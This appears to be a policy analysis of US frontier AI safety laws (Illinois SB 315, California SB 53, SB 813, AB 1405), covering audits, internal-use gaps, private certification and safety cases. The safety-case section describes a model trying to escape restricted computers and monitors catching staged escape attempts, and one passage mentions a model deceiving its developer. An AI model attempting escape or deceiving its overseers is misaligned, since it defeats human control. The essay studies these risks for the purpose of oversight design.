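Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that it goes further than the California and New York laws by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor must understand frontier model safety and have no financial interest in the developer, and its fee may not depend on the findings. In its report, the auditor must state whether the developer substantially complied, explain any material departures, and assess the developer's internal controls.

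METR points out that this is an audit of procedure. The auditor checks whether the developer wrote, published and followed its framework, but does not have to check whether its models are safe. Such an audit could catch the manager who let researchers use a model before the testers had finished, because the framework promised the tests first, but it would miss a test so easy that no model could fail it.

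The developer also chooses the auditor and can choose another the next year. Gujarat's old system worked the same way and produced false reports, even though it limited auditors to three years at each plant. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), which rewrote the bill in May, set no limit on how many years an auditor can serve. It also let the developer bar the auditor from copying documents or taking notes away. These restrictions protect secrets, but they make it harder for a second auditor to check the first one's work.

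The developer redacts the report, and the state receives only the redacted copy. An attorney general checking whether the redactions hid a serious failure would have to start with the developer's description of what it removed.

OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill, according to the Daily Herald. Their support doesn't show whether they want better oversight of the whole industry or expected the audit to cost them little, since companies will accept a duty they can satisfy cheaply, according to Krawiec's account of lobbying. The audit is still an improvement on the Californian act, which doesn't require anyone outside the company to check anything.

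### Models used only inside the company

Most product laws apply when a company sells something, but a developer can run its most capable model internally for months before selling it. Kwon and Casper examined how four sets of rules, three in force or enacted and one proposed, deal with such models, and found three gaps.

Some AI laws do not make clear which internally used models they cover. California's act covers models that a developer uses "extensively" inside the company but does not define the word. New York's has the same problem. The European rules seem to cover a system that a company puts into service for its own use, but they exempt systems whose only purpose is scientific research. A developer could argue that using a model to help design its successor is research. Under the proposed federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, the government could act only once a developer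 had released a system.

Reports due on fixed dates can miss changes to internal models. Developers can retrain an internal model or connect it to new tools at any time, because no customer depends on a stable version. California asks for summaries of internal risk every three months, but does not specify which changes require a new summary before the next one is due. Under the European Code, a developer must reassess a model when its capabilities change materially, but the developer largely decides which changes are material.

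Regulators lack information about developers' internal models. They cannot ask about a model they do not know exists, and New York's register lists developers but not their internal models. California receives summaries rather than the underlying test data and has no independent way to check those summaries. The European model report is due when a developer puts a model on the market, so the main document for a purely internal model is the general framework.

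California requires a developer to send a summary of "any assessment" of the risk from internal use, so a developer can reduce what it must report by doing fewer assessments. The developer can also replace the three-month schedule with another "reasonable" one that it chooses.

The duty to report incidents closes only a small part of these gaps. In California, a reportable incident generally involves death, injury or catastrophic damage. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face in July 2026 would not count if it injured nobody and did less than $1 billion of damage, unless the model had also deceived its developer in a way that made a catastrophe materially more likely. The European Code is broader and requires signatories to report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days.

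### Protection from lawsuits in return for private oversight

A victim of misuse might sue the developer under tort law, which lets people claim compensation for harm that others have wrongfully caused. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the policy analyst Dean Ball proposes that developers should be able to avoid some of these claims by opting in to oversight by a private body that the government has authorised. If the body certified that the developer met a heightened standard of care, nobody could bring a tort claim against the developer for harm that its customers did with its models. Several such bodies would compete on cost, technical standards and ways of checking compliance.

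Ball thinks that ordinary regulators would adapt too slowly to AI and that nobody yet knows which approach to oversight works best. Competition between private bodies would let several approaches operate at the same time.

This is a strong form of compliance credit. The developer earns it with a certificate and pays nothing for one class of claims. In the earlier worked example, a prosecutor who let firms off entirely had to detect more than half of all cosmetic programmes to make the effective one worth buying. Competition between certifying bodies adds another problem, because developers can choose the one that requires the least of them.

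An invented example illustrates how much the government's supervision of these bodies matters. Suppose a developer expects misuse claims of $60 million a year and could prevent three-quarters of them by spending $20 million on safeguards.

| Situation | Cost without safeguards | Cost with safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| No protection from claims | $60m | $35m |
| Protection from a strict body, which requires the safeguards | not available | $20m |
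| Protection from a lax body, which charges $2m | $2m | $22m |

Without protection from lawsuits, the developer buys the safeguards. If a lax body is available, it uses that body instead, and victims bear the full $60 million. The government could withdraw protection from the clients of any body it finds to be lax, but the developer would then prefer the strict body only if it put the chance of withdrawal above 30 per cent a year. The government might also hesitate to use this power, since it would expose every client of that body to lawsuits at once.

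Protection can do some good if all the bodies are strict. When expected claims are between $20 million and about $27 million, a developer would buy the safeguards to get protection, but would otherwise rather pay the claims. Above that range, the developer would buy the safeguards anyway, and below that range, the protection is worth too little to justify buying them.

Ball anticipates a "race to the bottom". He answers that the government would authorise and oversee the bodies, and that his proposal includes safeguards against such a race. The reward also covers only customers' misuse and not, for instance, claims under civil rights or consumer protection law. Joining would be voluntary, so a developer that stayed out would remain open to lawsuits. These limits reduce what the public gives up if a certificate turns out to be worthless, but they do not help a government recognise one. A government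 that could do that reliably would have less need of private bodies.

His argument is stronger where lawsuits deter very little. A victim of a cyberattack may never learn which model the attacker used, or be unable to prove that it made a difference. If a developer expects few lawsuits, leaving it open to them does little to protect the public. But such a developer also has little reason to pay for a strict oversight body, so a legislature would probably have to require one.

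### What California granted

Ball was a fellow at Fathom. *SB 813* (2026), by the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses, names Fathom as the source of a Californian bill based on a similar idea. The bill changed so much in the legislature that descriptions of its early versions are now misleading.

Under one draft of the bill described in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the attorney general would have approved private bodies for three years at a time. If one of these bodies had certified a model, a court hearing a claim for injury or property damage would have presumed that the developer took reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. A later version replaced this scheme with a state commission, which, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, would have written both minimum standards and more advanced ones. The final law includes neither the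 certification scheme nor the commission.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organisations" and procedures for suspending them. Developers don't have to use these organisations, and those that do get no immunity and no presumption in their favour. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed the identified standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

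That phrase still lets a developer show the audit to a jury, and a plaintiff can use an unfavourable one against the developer. Courts may give good audits more and more weight, as lower courts did with harassment policies. The law also requires working groups on standards to include engineers from competing AI companies. Edelman's history of grievance procedures suggests how these groups could turn industry practice into the legal standard. The groups must also include safety experts, who may help if they have data on what works.

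A second law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must open a public register by 1 January 2029, and from that date only registered auditors may carry out the audits the law covers. The public can report misconduct by auditors, and the state can remove auditors from the register. An earlier version barred auditors from working for a client in the twelve months before or after an audit. The signed version forbids them to seek or accept a job with the client during the audit, and has a general rule against conflicts of interest. An auditor could therefore give a developer a lenient report and apply for a job there as soon as the audit ends.

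Together, the two laws create a supply of auditors before California has required frontier developers to hire any. Illinois requires them to do so from 2028, a year before California's register has to open.

### Safety cases before training continues

OpenAI has proposed that the law require a safety case before a training run continues. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers write them for systems such as railways and nuclear plants.

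For a training run, the main claim might be that the model cannot escape from its restricted computers before the next review. Two narrower claims would support it: that the model lacks the skill to break out, and that monitors would notice an attempt in time to stop it. Tests of the model would be evidence for the first claim, and staged escape attempts would be evidence for the second. If the monitors missed three of twenty staged attempts, a reader could see that the second claim had weakened.

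The main advantage of a rule on safety cases is its timing. California requires a report by the day a developer releases a model, which is too late to prevent an accident during training. An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to put safety measures in place before they began training a model. Governor Newsom vetoed it, and Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that the legislature left those requirements out when it passed SB 53 in 2025. A rule on safety cases would again set a condition on training, but developers would have to provide evidence rather than adopt prescribed measures such as a way to shut down the model completely.

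A developer can also write a cosmetic safety case. The people who write it usually want the run to continue, so they may collect the evidence in its favour and leave out the rest. A long and well-organised argument can make this harder to notice. Three requirements would help:

- The developer must include the best evidence against each claim, including every test it repeated.
- It must state before the run which results would stop it.
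- Someone whose pay and career do not depend on the project must be able to reject the case.

The effect of the last requirement depends on who must accept the safety case. If the developer's own executives can accept it, the law only adds a document. Requiring a regulator's acceptance would create a licence to train, and the regulator would need experts who can answer quickly. If training paused for three two-week reviews, the run would take six weeks longer. As a compromise, the law could let the run continue during each review but stop the developer from giving the model new permissions until the reviewer had answered. This would reduce the delay, though it would not protect against a danger already present in the run.

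### A clause-by-clause assessment of SB 53

California's act is the best one to test in detail, because it is in force and other states have copied much of it. The table shows how a developer that wanted to change nothing could satisfy each clause. The costs use the invented rates from the earlier audit contract, $700,000 for an audit and $8,000 for a week of one person's work.

| What the clause requires | Cosmetic way to satisfy it | What would expose this | Amendment | Main cost to the developer |
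|---|---|---|---|---|
| A framework on ten topics, which the developer must follow | Promise only what the company already does | Comparing the promises with those of competitors | For each topic, name a measure, a limit, and what happens beyond it | Less freedom to change plans |
| A published reason within 30 days of a material change | Drop a limit, release the model, then explain | The dates of the change and the release | A weaker rule takes effect 30 days after publication | Up to 30 days' delay |
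| Summaries of risk assessments with each new model | Run easy tests | An outsider's own tests | A yearly audit by a state-appointed auditor who can see and repeat any test | $700,000 a year |
| Summaries of any assessment of internal use | Assess rarely | Logs of how staff use the models | A confidential register of internal models, updated when one gains new permissions | About $830,000 a year for two staff |
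| No materially false statements, except reasonable ones in good faith | Keep bad news away from the executives who sign | Testers' messages to their managers | A named executive certifies each statement after questioning the testers | Executives' time |
| A justification for any redaction | Describe damaging evidence as a trade secret | The full copy, which the developer must keep for five years | The attorney general's experts can read the full copy on the premises | Some risk of leaks |
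| Reports of critical incidents within 15 days of discovery | Monitor little, so as to discover little | Staged incidents that the monitors should catch | Confidential reports of near misses too | About $420,000 a year for one employee |
| An anonymous reporting channel for risk staff | Run a channel that nobody trusts | Sample reports and interviews with former staff | Open the channel to all staff and contractors | More reports to investigate |

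A developer could satisfy most of the act with a cosmetic programme. The main obstacle is the duty to follow its own framework, which the act enforces by punishing broken promises. But the act sets almost no minimum for what a company has to promise, so a developer can make the duty easier to meet by promising less. This is why the first of the amendments is the most important.

The whistleblower clause is the hardest to satisfy only on paper. Staff who use the internal reporting channel must receive monthly updates, and directors must see the reports every quarter, except those that accuse them. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue without waiting for the attorney general. If the employee shows that reporting contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway. These protections cover only employees who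 are responsible for handling the risk of critical incidents. Others can rely on California's general whistleblower law when they report a violation, but may have less protection when they report a danger that breaks no rule.

The amendments with cost estimates would together cost a company about $1.95 million a year, which is less than 0.4 per cent of revenue for the smallest company that would have to pay. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) reports an estimate that running an earlier version of the auditor register would cost the state $5 million to $10 million a year. Appointing auditors and settling disputes would probably add to that, though a levy on developers could cover it.

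Penalties would have to rise as well. Suppose a developer saves $20 million by letting researchers use a model before its safety tests are finished. If the authorities learn of one such case in twenty, only a fine above $400 million would deter it. If a yearly audit catches half of them, a fine above $40 million is enough. With the present limit of $1 million, even that audit would deter only shortcuts worth less than $500,000. The act does not define what counts as a single violation, so a court could perhaps count each day of early use separately. The fine for three weeks of early use could then reach $21 million, but that would outweigh the saving only if the authorities caught nearly every case.

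**Small developers.** Stricter rules could burden companies that cannot afford a compliance department. The amendments about frameworks, audits and internal use would apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million. Smaller frontier developers must publish basic facts about each model, report critical incidents, avoid making false statements and respect whistleblowers. The amendment on near misses could exempt them. Ball warns that a fixed limit on computing power will gradually cover ordinary firms as computing gets cheaper, so he would regulate companies rather than models. California's revenue limit removes much of this danger, but it also lets a small company with a very dangerous model escape most of the act. The legislature admitted that it might need another law for that case.

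Tests for loss of control are still immature, so a law that prescribed today's tests could keep companies using bad ones. This is a reason not to write particular tests into the statute. It is a weaker objection to the first proposed amendment, which would let each developer choose its measure and replace it with a better one. The 30-day wait should apply only when the new rule is weaker, and an auditor could decide disputes about which rules are weaker. Developers would still lose some flexibility, and a company that found a serious flaw in its test would need permission to drop it immediately.

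A developer that has to report near misses may look less hard for them. California's act exempts incident reports and internal-use summaries from public-records requests, but it doesn't stop the attorney general from using them in a lawsuit. Legislators could adopt Garrett and Mitchell's bargain and bar the state from using a near-miss report as evidence. A developer that filed a false report, or none, would lose this protection. The attorney general could still use any developer's ordinary logs and messages. The protection should not cover incidents that injured someone, because victims would lose evidence they need.
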